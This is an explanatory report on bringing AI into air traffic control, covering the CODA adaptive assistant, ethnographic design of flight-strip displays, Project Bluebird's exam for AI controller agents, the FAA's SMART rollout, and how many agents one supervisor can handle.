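| Manual | Monitors and informs | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | The task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task | The task moves to CODA |

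These modes are levels of automation, but the rules and display around them deal with coordination. The difference between Proactive-Light and Proactive-Strong matters most when the controller is busy. Proactive-Light needs the controller's approval, which takes attention, so a busy controller may get no help. Proactive-Strong helps without approval, but the controller may not notice that the system has taken over the task.

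CODA chooses a mode by rating the traffic, the routine tasks and the controller's mental state from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and in the near future. For the mental state, a high rating means that the controller needs support. Each score is a weighted average of the two ratings:

score = (current weight × current rating) + (future weight × predicted rating)

The two weights add up to 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, medium traffic that CODA predicts will become heavy scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. CODA gives more help if that score stays above a threshold for long enough, and gives less only when it falls below a lower threshold. With thresholds of 2.3 and 1.9, for example, a score that moves between 2.2 and 2.4 can't keep switching the mode back and forth.

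The mental-state rating comes from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that other things can affect these signals. CODA can't enter Proactive-Strong if confidence in the rating is too low. But because CODA uses the highest score, a high mental-state rating could trigger more help by itself, even though, according to the accompanying description, it should count only when traffic or tasks are also demanding.

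The display shows who owns each task. Cards for the flights move between a controller's column and a CODA column, and a proposed transfer sits between the two. A timeline shows upcoming tasks and when decisions are due. When something changes, a short notice states what changed and why, which flight it affects, what will happen next and what the controller can do. The controller can request more detail.

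### The limits controllers set

The team developed CODA through three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. In total, eight expert controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, and five students took part. Their comments changed the design considerably.

The prototype originally gave controllers five seconds to veto a transfer. At the last workshop they called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA started it. After that point, a controller can resume responsibility but has to correct any mistake through normal procedures.

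Controllers wanted to see mode changes five or six minutes ahead because they plan their traffic that far in advance, and they found three minutes' notice uncomfortable. They preferred a simple fatigue warning to a continuous display of their mental state, and asked for a symbol on the radar beside anything CODA had changed. They wanted to use CODA only moderately, to keep their skills.

They wanted tasks that nobody owned to appear between the other two columns rather than in a separate one. More importantly, they insisted that no task is permanently routine. For example, a controller may deliberately delay an instruction to keep an option open, and an assistant that completes it would spoil the plan.

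Only two expert controllers attended the last workshop, which produced the veto and preview times. These times are good starting points for a test, but not established standards. The workshops also covered what controllers would accept, but didn't measure whether they noticed transfers sooner or worked more safely.

### Guidance from controllers and the European regulator

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) recommends much the same safeguards. AI tools should act as assistants within existing teams, and controllers should remain active in the main work. Designers should plan for tool failure by providing clear modes, fallback procedures, training and displays that help people take tasks back quickly. IFATCA accepts extra workload only if safety and the ability to handle surprises improve in return. IFATCA represents controllers and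 belongs to the CODA consortium, so its agreement with the CODA workshops is not independent confirmation.

Its 2024 guidance gives employers four steps for introducing a tool:

1. Explain why they need it and whether it solves the right problem.
2. Rate its effect on each of ten official controller competencies, from −2 for strongly negative to +2 for strongly positive.
3. Study how controllers actually do the work, including how they detect and recover from errors.
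4. Test the tool with realistic traffic, including heavy workloads and bad weather.

The second step could show that a tool improves traffic flow but weakens teamwork. IFATCA recognises that raters may be biased, particularly if they oppose the tool. It recommends studying the work in several ways because controllers don't always fully describe what they do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still classifies AI by level, but its current scheme also distinguishes how people and AI coordinate. Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers human-AI teaming under human oversight. In Level 2A (cooperation), the person and the AI follow a division of tasks set in advance. In Level 2B (collaboration), they can change their strategy and division of tasks in real time, which requires communication and a shared understanding of the situation. Level 3 covers more advanced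 automation.

EASA guidance published in 2024 defines Levels 2A and 2B. A tool that always prepares standard arrival routes and leaves everything else to the controller would fit Level 2A. One that takes on more tasks as traffic increases would come closer to Level 2B. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration, not a mature Level 2B system. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

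A system's class doesn't determine who is responsible for its mistakes. IFATCA argues that responsibility should reflect who actually had control and knowledge, and that controllers can't reasonably be held fully accountable for errors in opaque tools they didn't help design. By that standard, a controller who had five seconds to veto a transfer while talking to a pilot had formal authority over the transfer but very little control.

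## Can field observations be turned into better designs?

IFATCA advises employers to study how controllers actually work before giving them a new tool. Around 1990 a team at Lancaster University tried to build a tool from such a study. The sociologists who had watched British controllers use flight strips joined computer scientists to design an electronic display. Dave Randall and Richard Harper did the fieldwork, as Martin recalls, and John Hughes and Ian Sommerville led the team.

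Controllers had rejected earlier electronic displays. Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues suspected in *Cooperative Systems Design* that these displays did not support the way controllers actually divided their work. Most automation at the time helped one person at one screen, although a team had previously done the job.

### From field notes to a prototype

The developers visited the London control centre first to get a general understanding of the work. They then wrote software that could generate many different displays, while the ethnographer went back to observe in more detail. About once a month, the developers debriefed the ethnographer and asked about anything that looked hard to automate. The ethnographer usually then went back to the control room to look into their questions.

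The team depended on these meetings because only the person who had written the field notes could interpret them. The developers tried to reduce this dependence with a program called the Designer's Notepad, which Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues describe in *Integrating ethnography into the requirements engineering process*. The program kept the free-text notes beside more structured descriptions of the same task, so that a developer could trace a design decision back to an observation.

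When a proposed feature would prevent an action, the developers also asked the sociologists whether that action was critical. In *Sociologists can be Surprisingly Useful in Interactive Systems Design*, Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues call the sociologists' role here the "designer's conscience".

The prototype displayed images of flight strips from a shared database. It departed from three assumptions that the developers had considered good practice:

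| Usual assumption | What the fieldwork found | What the prototype did |
|---|---|---|
| The computer should sort records | Placing a strip by hand draws the controller's attention to it and to related strips | The controller placed each new strip, and the computer made room for it |
| The computer should take over repetitive tasks | Assistants fitting strips into coloured holders noticed errors, such as a familiar flight going to the wrong airport | The computer coloured the strip's border and checked the data, but an assistant still handed the strip over |
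| Users should be able to customise their displays | Supervisors walking past could spot trouble at a glance because the strips looked alike | Controllers could only switch between full-size and summarised strips |

The fieldwork showed that the assistants' error-checking mattered, but the developers still had to decide how to preserve it, and the team arrived at two different designs. Before the evaluation, Sommerville and colleagues had concluded that the assistant, not the computer, should assign the colours, because doing it by hand required reading the strip. In the later version, the computer assigned the colours, and the assistant had another chance to check for errors at the handover.

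### Why the project "faltered"

The computer scientists wanted to know which features of the paper system they could drop, which existed only because there was no computer, which had to stay exactly as they were, and which they could support in another way. The sociologists objected to these questions because they thought the work made sense only as a whole, so nobody could judge its parts separately. Sommerville and colleagues accepted this in principle, but pointed out that no one can build software without deciding what to leave out. The sociologists eventually agreed that they couldn't avoid such judgements.

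The two groups also misunderstood each other's vocabulary. The developers wrote a mathematical description of an aircraft's data and said it defined the "semantics", meaning how the data behaves in the program. This claim baffled the sociologists, for whom the meaning of something depended on who was looking at it and in what setting.

In a companion paper, *From ethnographic record to system design*, the sociologists Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992) describe each discipline translating its questions for the other. They see limits to how far an ethnographer can mediate between users and designers, and they discuss the conflicts of interest that come with technical change. The computer scientists had sorted the difficulties into communication, method and comprehension, which leaves out these conflicts. When users disagree, an ethnographer who speaks for them has to decide which ones to represent.

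In the same year the three sociologists published *Faltering from ethnography to design*. In *Faltering from ethnography to design by Bentley, Hughes, et al* (2020), the newsletter 1992 discusses it with another paper from the project and quotes the team's view that the characteristics of systems are "emergent properties of systems in use". If that is right, "faltering" is a fair description, because someone who has watched controllers use paper can't infer from that alone how they will use a display that doesn't exist yet. The team therefore had to build something, ask about it and go back to the control room.

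### One site, as it works today

One criticism of such studies is that they cover a single site and few people. *Designing with Ethnography*, a draft paper from the project, acknowledges that air traffic control is untypical. The controllers were highly trained, had similar needs and worked around one desk. When members of the group studied software designers, whose work is more loosely organised, their findings were interesting but less useful for specifying tools.

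A study of one control room can show that a practice exists and how it works there, but not how common it is, and it may miss rare events. The Lancaster fieldworkers never saw an air accident, a terrorist incident or even the onset of very severe weather, yet a display has to work in all of them.

A second criticism is that fieldwork favours existing practice, since an observer sees only what people do with their present tools. Much of what the Lancaster team learned was "negative" requirements, or things the system must not do. These protect valuable habits but can also protect pointless ones. Keeping the old ways also had a drawback in London, where the existing system couldn't cope with much more traffic.

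Sommerville and colleagues reply that they did more than copy the paper system. They added automatic checks and also tried displays that combined the strips with the radar. But they ruled out automatic sorting because they believed controllers would notice less if a computer sorted the strips. The American experiments in which controllers couldn't touch their strips give reason to doubt this, at least for people working alone, so the rule needed testing.

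### Dourish on "implications for design"

A third complaint is that the list of design recommendations that usually ends a published field study is often thin. In *Implications for Design*, Dourish (2006) blames the demand for such lists. Reviewers for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, tended to mark down fieldwork papers without one. A typical review read, "yes, it's all very interesting, but I don't understand its implications for design".

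Dourish argues that this demand treats ethnography as a way of collecting facts about users for designers. Ethnographers also interpret what happens and offer a way of thinking about it, and a bulleted list leaves most of that out. The demand also assumes that designers finish a technology before users receive it. In practice, people keep adapting technology to their own purposes, which Dourish considers a normal part of use that better design would not eliminate.

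One example is a study of the internet in Trinidad by Daniel Miller and Don Slater. Many Trinidadians had emigrated, and families used the internet to stay in touch, which they considered part of being Trinidadian. Miller and Slater concluded that the internet was an extension of everyday life and not a separate "virtual" world. No particular feature follows from this, but it undermines an assumption on which someone might base a whole product, and showing what not to build may be the most useful thing a study does.

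Dourish doesn't object to recommendations as such, and cites the Lancaster project as a case where fieldwork and design combined successfully. His argument about what ethnography can offer researchers is convincing, but it is less helpful to designers, who still need some way to tell whether a new way of thinking is an improvement. The recommendation not to sort the strips automatically leaves out most of what the sociologists knew about control rooms, but designers can test it by building two displays and comparing them.

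### Shorter studies, evaluations and patterns

Months of fieldwork rarely fit a commercial schedule. Joseph Goguen and Charlotte Linde proposed finding the problem areas first and sending ethnographers only to those. Sommerville and colleagues worried that an initial search using conventional methods would miss the problems that only fieldwork reveals. They preferred to start with broad observation and narrow it as the developers' questions became more specific.

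Designers also use quicker methods than ethnography. Contextual Inquiry relies largely on interviews, and cultural probes are packs of questionnaires and exercises that people complete themselves. Dourish considers both legitimate, but not cheaper versions of ethnography, because they produce different kinds of results. For example, an assistant who routinely corrects strips while fitting them into holders might not think to mention it in an interview.

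Researchers can instead do fieldwork on an existing design, which partly answers the charge of conservatism because they see what people do with the new tool. The timing matters, though. In *Center/TRACON Automation System*, Sanford, Harwood and colleagues (1993) criticised the standard practice of leaving field tests of air traffic automation until production and deployment, when changes are usually expensive.

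A third approach is to collect practices that recur at different sites. Sommerville, Martin and Rouncefield observed in *Informing the Requirements Process with Patterns of Cooperative Interaction* that researchers had paid little attention to reusing findings beyond the project that produced them. In *Patterns of Cooperative Interaction*, Martin and Sommerville define a "pattern" as having a general description and at least two comparable examples from field studies.

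One pattern, "Artefact as an audit trail", describes an object that carries a layered record of the work done on it, so that colleagues can see who did what and fix problems. *Artefact as an Audit Trail* gives the example of a catering firm's office where 17 people work on invoices. Each invoice collects stamps as it moves round the office, and its route depends on factors such as whether the chairman has to approve it. The second example is the flight strip, with its crossed-out levels and coloured ink. The University of St Andrews page describes each site under the same headings, including how the people are arranged, how the object represents the work and how they coordinate through it. This makes it easy to see, for example, that an invoice travels from desk to desk while a flight strip stays where the whole group can see it.

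Martin, Rouncefield and Sommerville have applied patterns to online services in local government planning, according to *Related Papers*. Suppose a council is replacing its paper planning files with a database. A designer who knows the pattern would look at how staff use the marks on the old files. If a planning officer uses crossed-out entries and initials to find out why an application has stalled, the database should show old entries next to new ones, with names attached. If the files also pass from desk to desk, as invoices do, nobody needs to read them from across the room, so the designer can ignore that part of the flight strip example.

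Patterns help designers see what to look for. But two examples can't show how often an arrangement occurs, or whether an office would do worse without it. The researchers also chose the examples for their similarity, so offices that manage well without an audit trail are unlikely to be among them.

### What would show that fieldwork helps

A convincing test would give several design teams the same brief. Half the teams would use fieldwork, and the others would spend the same time and money on another method. Controllers would then handle identical simulated traffic with each display, without knowing which method produced it.

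The number of design teams would matter as much as the number of controllers. If only one team used each method, the fieldwork team would have a 1 in 2 chance of producing the better display even if fieldwork made no difference. With four teams using each method, the chance that all four fieldwork displays would beat all four others would fall to 1 in 70, but this would mean paying for eight displays.

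A before-and-after study would be cheaper. Researchers could record errors and delays at a control centre for some months before and after a change, and compare them with those at a centre that had changed nothing.

The Lancaster project did neither, and its evidence that fieldwork improved the design is thin. The draft paper calls the team's confidence in the fieldwork "as much a matter of faith" as of evidence. Controllers had rejected earlier displays and reacted positively to the project's display, which is encouraging. But the sociologists had picked sympathetic controllers as the first assessors, and the prototype wasn't connected to a radar simulator, so the evaluation couldn't show whether it would help anyone control traffic better. The developers also suspected that a conventional analysis would have missed the cooperation between controllers, but they didn't do one to check.

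The ethnographer tested the project's prototype first, standing in for a controller, and found some relatively minor problems. Real controllers then found major defects that the ethnographer had missed. Sommerville and colleagues think this happened because an observer can't learn the technical side of the job just by watching. Fieldwork therefore seems a poor substitute for having controllers test a design, even if it guides the design well beforehand.

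### What a finding can specify for an AI system

Developers of a conventional program can turn a field finding into a rule that the program always follows. An AI system's behaviour comes from training and may change with each update, so a rule is reliable only if software outside the AI enforces it. For example, *Designing with Ethnography* concludes that if a computer changes a flight strip automatically, it must draw the controller's attention to the change and let the controller acknowledge it. Developers can build this requirement into the display, so that it applies with any version of the AI. They can also deny the AI permission to reorder strips.

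Developers can't guarantee that an AI agent will show good judgement, but field observations can help them test for it. Air traffic controllers in London sometimes deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting headings to free airspace for solving another problem, then separated them shortly afterwards. The conflict alert system of the time couldn't tell these cases from real conflicts. Developers could turn such episodes into test scenarios and run them after every update to the agent.

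Developers still couldn't determine from the finding how long the agent should stay silent. If it speaks at once, it interrupts a controller who is already handling the situation, but if it waits too long, it speaks too late to help one who has forgotten. Developers have to set the limit by weighing these risks and testing the result with controllers.

Tests based on ordinary shifts also leave out emergencies that fieldworkers haven't seen. An agent could pass every test and still behave badly in a severe storm. The Lancaster team wanted to combine observations with hypothetical scenarios, which controllers could help write.

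Findings about how staff cope with a particular version go out of date fastest. For instance, a reminder to double-check the agent's advice on descents would misdirect controllers if the next version made its mistakes on turns. A few days of observation after each major update would be more likely to catch such a change than a longer study completed before the first release.

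## What has happened where AI has entered control rooms?

There are two recent cases in air traffic control. In Britain, researchers gave AI agents an exam designed for trainee controllers. The results are detailed but come from a simulator. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI tool on real traffic in September 2026, and most of the figures about it come from the FAA itself.

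### An exam for AI controllers

Project Bluebird, whose ethnographers described controllers' trust contours, also builds AI agents that can direct aircraft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested two of these agents against the first course that NATS gives new controllers. They argue that researchers have usually simplified air traffic control to suit their technology, so a good result is weak evidence that the technology could do the real job.

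The course lasts five months. Trainees work through about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, where they speak by radio to someone playing the pilots and record their instructions on paper flight strips. The team adapted the course for software agents in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. It recreated the exercises in a "digital twin", a computer model of the airspace and its aircraft. Developers could run their agents on the training exercises as often as they liked, but the exam exercises were hidden from them, as they are from trainees.

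For the exam, each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor wrote a report on each exercise and graded every competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then considered all three of an agent's reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. The exam has no fixed pass mark, so the assessor may overlook an isolated slip but is likely to fail a candidate who repeats a flaw in technique.

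One agent, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient paths by repeatedly adjusting each aircraft's planned route and altitude. Neither is a language model, and neither learned to control traffic from examples, so their grades are a poor guide to what other kinds of AI could do.

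| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (giving effective instructions) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (meeting agreements with the next sector) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

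Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had required every solution to meet the agreed exit altitudes. At Hawk's first attempt, the assessor noted three cases of aircraft leaving the sector at the wrong altitude. One was so far off that it involved two other sectors, and Hawk had not circled the aircraft to lose height. The developers then changed the rules to give exit altitudes more priority and detect conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed altitude.

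That is real progress in seven months, but the developers had the assessor's comments on the first attempt. If the second attempt used the same three exercises, some of the improvement may not carry over to other exercises.

In January, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling, although both were unsatisfactory overall. Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's higher score to the experts who helped shape its rules, which produced techniques that instructors recognised. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Falcon would probably be harder for a controller working beside it to anticipate, even when its paths were shorter.

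### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Both agents did so throughout their exercises, according to the assessors' comments, yet both failed on safety. The course also requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep the aircraft apart without further instructions.

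Suppose one airliner is flying level at 31,000 feet. The crew of another, at 27,000 feet, wants to climb to 35,000, and the two aircraft's paths will cross in six minutes. At 1,000 feet a minute, the climbing aircraft will be 2,000 feet above the other when they cross, so an instruction to climb straight to 35,000 feet should work. But if it climbs a third more slowly than expected, the two will be at the same altitude when they cross.

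A controller who ensures separation tells the pilot to climb only to 30,000 feet, and allows the rest of the climb after the two aircraft have passed each other. If the radio fails or the controller forgets, the climbing aircraft still levels off 1,000 feet below the other. This takes an extra instruction and perhaps extra fuel.

The assessor found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction that it corrected by turning aircraft. A computer that counted only how often aircraft came too close would have given Hawk a perfect score.

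Such a count would also provide little evidence in an exam this short. If errors happened at random, an agent that let aircraft get too close twice an hour on average would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 90 minutes without doing so. An instructor who watches the agent's technique can spot a dangerous habit before it causes a loss of separation.

Ensuring separation matters even more when a person and an agent work together. A controller might accept an agent's instruction and then turn to another problem. If the instruction is safe only if someone follows it up, the controller and the agent may each leave the next step to the other. An instruction that stays safe without follow-up gives the controller time to notice that neither has acted, or to take over if the agent fails.

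### Can instructors judge a machine consistently?

Since the grades depend on instructors' judgement, Carvell and colleagues checked how well different instructors agreed. They used the digital twin to replay 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes each, some controlled by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors independently scored each scenario.

The average rank correlation between instructors' scores for the runs was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. It is 1 when everyone agrees and would average about 0.14 if seven instructors scored at random. The instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees, which suggests that the agents' unfamiliar style did not make them harder to judge.

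This supports using instructors as examiners, though the instructors were far from unanimous. Two instructors can also rank the runs in the same order but disagree about which should pass. Each agent had three exercises and one final assessor, so a borderline result could easily have been different. Hawk's failure on safety seems more reliable because it is based on several examples of the same flaw.

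The researchers also fed trainees' recorded instructions into the digital twin to check whether its aircraft followed the same flight paths as those at the training college. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8 per cent of aircraft strayed by more than half the required separation, and the team checked that these deviations did not create or remove conflicts.

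### What the exam left out

The team wanted to test the core task of keeping aircraft apart, so they removed objectives that were outside that task and would have complicated the engineering. Much of what they removed involves how controllers work with other people.

| Skill | What happened in the exam | Who depends on it in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to pilots | The agent sent text commands from a fixed set, and could send several at once | Pilots, and colleagues who listen in |
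| Checking that pilots repeat instructions correctly | Not assessed | Pilots, whose mistakes the controller can catch |
| Negotiating with neighbouring sectors | The simulator supplied the agreements in advance | Controllers in those sectors |
| Keeping flight strips up to date | The simulator updated the strips automatically | Colleagues at the same desk, and whoever takes over |

The exam covered only one of the ten criteria for communication, which was whether the agent transferred aircraft to the next sector in time. Hawk's satisfactory grade for coordination therefore means that it met the agreements it was given. The exam didn't test whether it could have reached those agreements itself. When an aircraft can't make its agreed altitude, for example, a controller may have to telephone a busy colleague and find an altitude that suits both of them.

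The simulator's automatic record would let a controller look up Hawk's instructions, but in a real control room people also learn from seeing a colleague move or mark a flight strip. Because the agent worked alone, the exam couldn't show what a controller would need in place of those cues.

Even a full pass would therefore show only that an agent could do part of a trainee's job. The course is the first stage of training, and Carvell and colleagues acknowledge that it is simpler than live air traffic control. To test joint work, researchers could ask a controller to take over from Hawk halfway through an exercise, then measure how long the controller takes to work out what Hawk was doing and which of its plans are unfinished.

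### From the simulator towards live traffic

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe the project's aim to run the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace. In a shadow trial, an agent receives data on real traffic and decides what it would do, while controllers continue to direct the aircraft. The project also planned trials with several agents in several real sectors. In January 2026, its developers were still working on the software to receive live data.

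Keane and colleagues had also not yet claimed that the digital twin was accurate enough for its intended uses, and were still gathering evidence for this. The twin represents the airspace above 19,500 feet that NATS manages from its London Area centre. It includes only a simplified version of the lower airspace around London's airports, where traffic changes more quickly.

A shadow trial would expose an agent to real weather and traffic instead of designed exercises. But if the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the real traffic from then on shows the results of the controller's decision. Researchers have to simulate the results of the agent's decision, so their conclusion depends on how accurate the digital twin is. A shadow trial also wouldn't show how controllers respond to an agent's advice unless they could see it.

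### What British controllers want from an AI colleague

Rob Procter, one of the project's ethnographers, described controllers' expectations in an August 2026 article republished by Stuff. One tactical controller is normally responsible for each sector. Adding controllers to handle more traffic could therefore mean redrawing the sectors, which is one reason for the interest in AI.

Procter describes an arrangement in which an agent would watch a sector continuously and recommend instructions, and the controller would decide whether they were appropriate. One controller imagined a "support controller" whose suggestions controllers could accept or decline, and found the idea interesting "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

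Controllers worried about "black boxes" because they need to know when to accept a recommendation and when to reject it. Procter says they would need to understand both how the system reached its decision and why. For example, an agent might show that it compared three possible turns without revealing that it rejected one because of an aircraft about to enter the sector. One of the project's proposals is that the agent always show which aircraft it took into account and why.

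That would let a controller see quickly that the agent had overlooked an aircraft, though not that it was unaware of a telephone agreement.

One of the controllers recalled being nervous when automatic conflict alerts arrived, then gaining confidence in them and learning the few situations in which their predictions were wrong. Controllers may take longer to learn when to rely on an agent's recommendations. They can check a conflict alert by looking at whether the two aircraft are converging, but several instructions might resolve the conflict, and they have to judge whether the agent chose a good one.

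Controllers also described a more limited role than the one the agents perform in the exam. Keane and colleagues place the agents between Levels 2 and 3 of the European scheme, because they can choose and carry out actions with some scope for a person to override them. An agent that does this well could still be a poor adviser if checking its recommendations took a controller longer than thinking of a solution.

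Procter found the controllers cautiously optimistic. One saw an advantage in an agent that could consider a flight's whole path, since a small change of speed or heading in one sector can make a big difference later. The controllers were describing expectations, and they might change their minds after a month with a working system.

### The American tool and the people it advises

The FAA's tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), also covers more than one sector, but it helps traffic managers rather than giving instructions to aircraft. These managers try to prevent more flights from arriving in an area than its controllers or airports can handle.

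SMART is part of a new system for the FAA's national Command Center, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The department says staff often have to use many screens and spreadsheets because the information they need, such as weather and airport capacity, is in separate systems. The new software combines this information and predicts where demand will exceed capacity. It also lets the FAA and airlines use the same forecast when they plan routes and departure times.

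The FAA first used SMART on 21 September 2026, around Washington, D.C. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic and controller staffing, to find congestion hours or days ahead. On 10 November the FAA announced SMART's expansion to all 22 of the centres that handle aircraft between airports.

As Ryan explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), a recommendation passes through several hands:

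1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The Command Center sends them to individual air traffic control facilities.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to act on them.

Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore has less authority than the adaptive assistant CODA, which can take over a routine task unless the controller objects.

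This arrangement gives people several chances to stop a bad recommendation, but they may also rely on one another too much. A local manager could assume that the specialists in Washington had checked a forecast, while the specialists might assume that the manager would notice anything odd about local conditions. An observer could find out whether this happens by following some recommendations from Washington to a facility and recording what each person checked.

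SMART can affect controllers who never use it. A flight that avoids a crowded sector passes through a different one, whose controller gets an extra aircraft. SMART's staffing data should help it avoid sending traffic where too few controllers are on duty, if the data are current.

### What the first results show

Ryan quotes the FAA's figures up to the nationwide expansion. The agency had rerouted 180 flights with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons in total. Over 50 days, that averages three or four rerouted flights a day.

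The figures come from early use around Washington, so they don't show how SMART performs nationwide. A fuller assessment would also count the recommendations that managers rejected and any delays that rerouting caused for other flights. Even if all the savings in time and fuel are real, they measure efficiency and don't show whether SMART makes controllers' work easier or safer.

Airlines have used this kind of software for longer. In NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines said the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow its flights, were sceptical at first. He said it took a while to convince them that the software was an aid and would not "run rogue", but they accepted it relatively quickly once they saw results, which were almost immediate. This is the airline's own account of real use, and the dispatchers might describe it differently.

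Traffic managers may find it harder to learn when to trust SMART. If it predicts congestion for the following afternoon, managers reroute some flights, and no congestion develops, they can't tell whether the rerouting prevented it or the forecast was wrong. They would learn more from the recommendations they rejected, because nobody intervened to prevent the predicted congestion in those cases. The FAA could compare those forecasts with what happened and tell managers the conditions in which SMART was usually wrong.

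### Objections from controllers and Congress

The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART, as Daleo reported in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* (2026). But in April, before the launch, WYSU (2026) quoted the union's leader, Nick Daniels, welcoming technology that takes over routine work and lets controllers concentrate on what is critical.

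On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. If so, those staff had little chance to find out before the launch how the tool would affect their work.

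The lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before the FAA expanded it. The FAA expanded it 50 days after the launch, so if the evaluation began at the launch, it still had 40 days to run. Ryan notes that the FAA did not answer the questions about testing and training in its announcement of the expansion.

Some critics quoted by NPR were more concerned about priorities and doubted that SMART would solve the bigger problems of air traffic control. The programme is part of a 12-year, $875 million contract with the company Air Space Intelligence (Rose, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). One of the bigger problems is a shortage of controllers, which the FAA acknowledges. A conversation with the agency's head eased some of the worries of Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia (Graham, *Transportation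 works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026).

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led to a nationwide ground stop, which kept aircraft from taking off. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor and said that SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This separation should prevent many faults in SMART from spreading to controllers' equipment, but it wouldn't help traffic managers who had come to depend on SMART's forecasts and suddenly lost them.

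SMART was in use nationwide when 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA on 24 November, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). They said they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate it and how air traffic control would keep operating if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the deployment, and asked for a reply by 30 November.

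## How many AI agents or vehicles can one person supervise?

The controllers in Project Bluebird imagined one AI agent helping with one sector of airspace. But driverless car companies have a few dozen staff supporting thousands of vehicles, and many programmers now run several AI agents at once. Researchers who study people working with robots use the term "fan-out" for the largest number of machines one person can handle.

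### Calculating fan-out

Fan-out depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again, including the time to understand its situation. A person can attend to other machines during the neglect time, so:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

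If an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. After helping one agent, the supervisor spends 3 minutes on each of the other four and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

One person can attend to all five agents only if they need help one at a time. Each agent needs attention for 3 minutes in every 15, or a fifth of the time. If they need it independently of one another, then 33 per cent of the time none of them needs attention (0.8⁵), 41 per cent of the time exactly one does (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴), and 26 per cent of the time two or more need it at once. With three agents, that last figure falls to 10 per cent.

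Even 26 per cent is too low, because it is calculated as if every agent gets help immediately. With one supervisor, an agent may have to wait, and others may stop in the meantime. If both times vary randomly around their averages, following the exponential distribution common in queueing models, two or more of the five agents need attention 55 per cent of the time, and an agent waits almost 4 minutes on average for the supervisor. With three agents, the average wait is about 1.4 minutes.

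How long a machine can acceptably wait for its supervisor depends on the effects of the delay. An idle coding agent wastes time, but an idle car may also block a road.

Failures with a shared cause are worse than separate failures that overlap by chance. If a network fault stops all five agents at once, the last one waits 12 minutes for the supervisor to start on it. The average times from ordinary days would not show this delay.

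### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

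The cars handled the blackout well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told city supervisors that the requests increasingly overloaded remote assistance as the blackout continued into the evening. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

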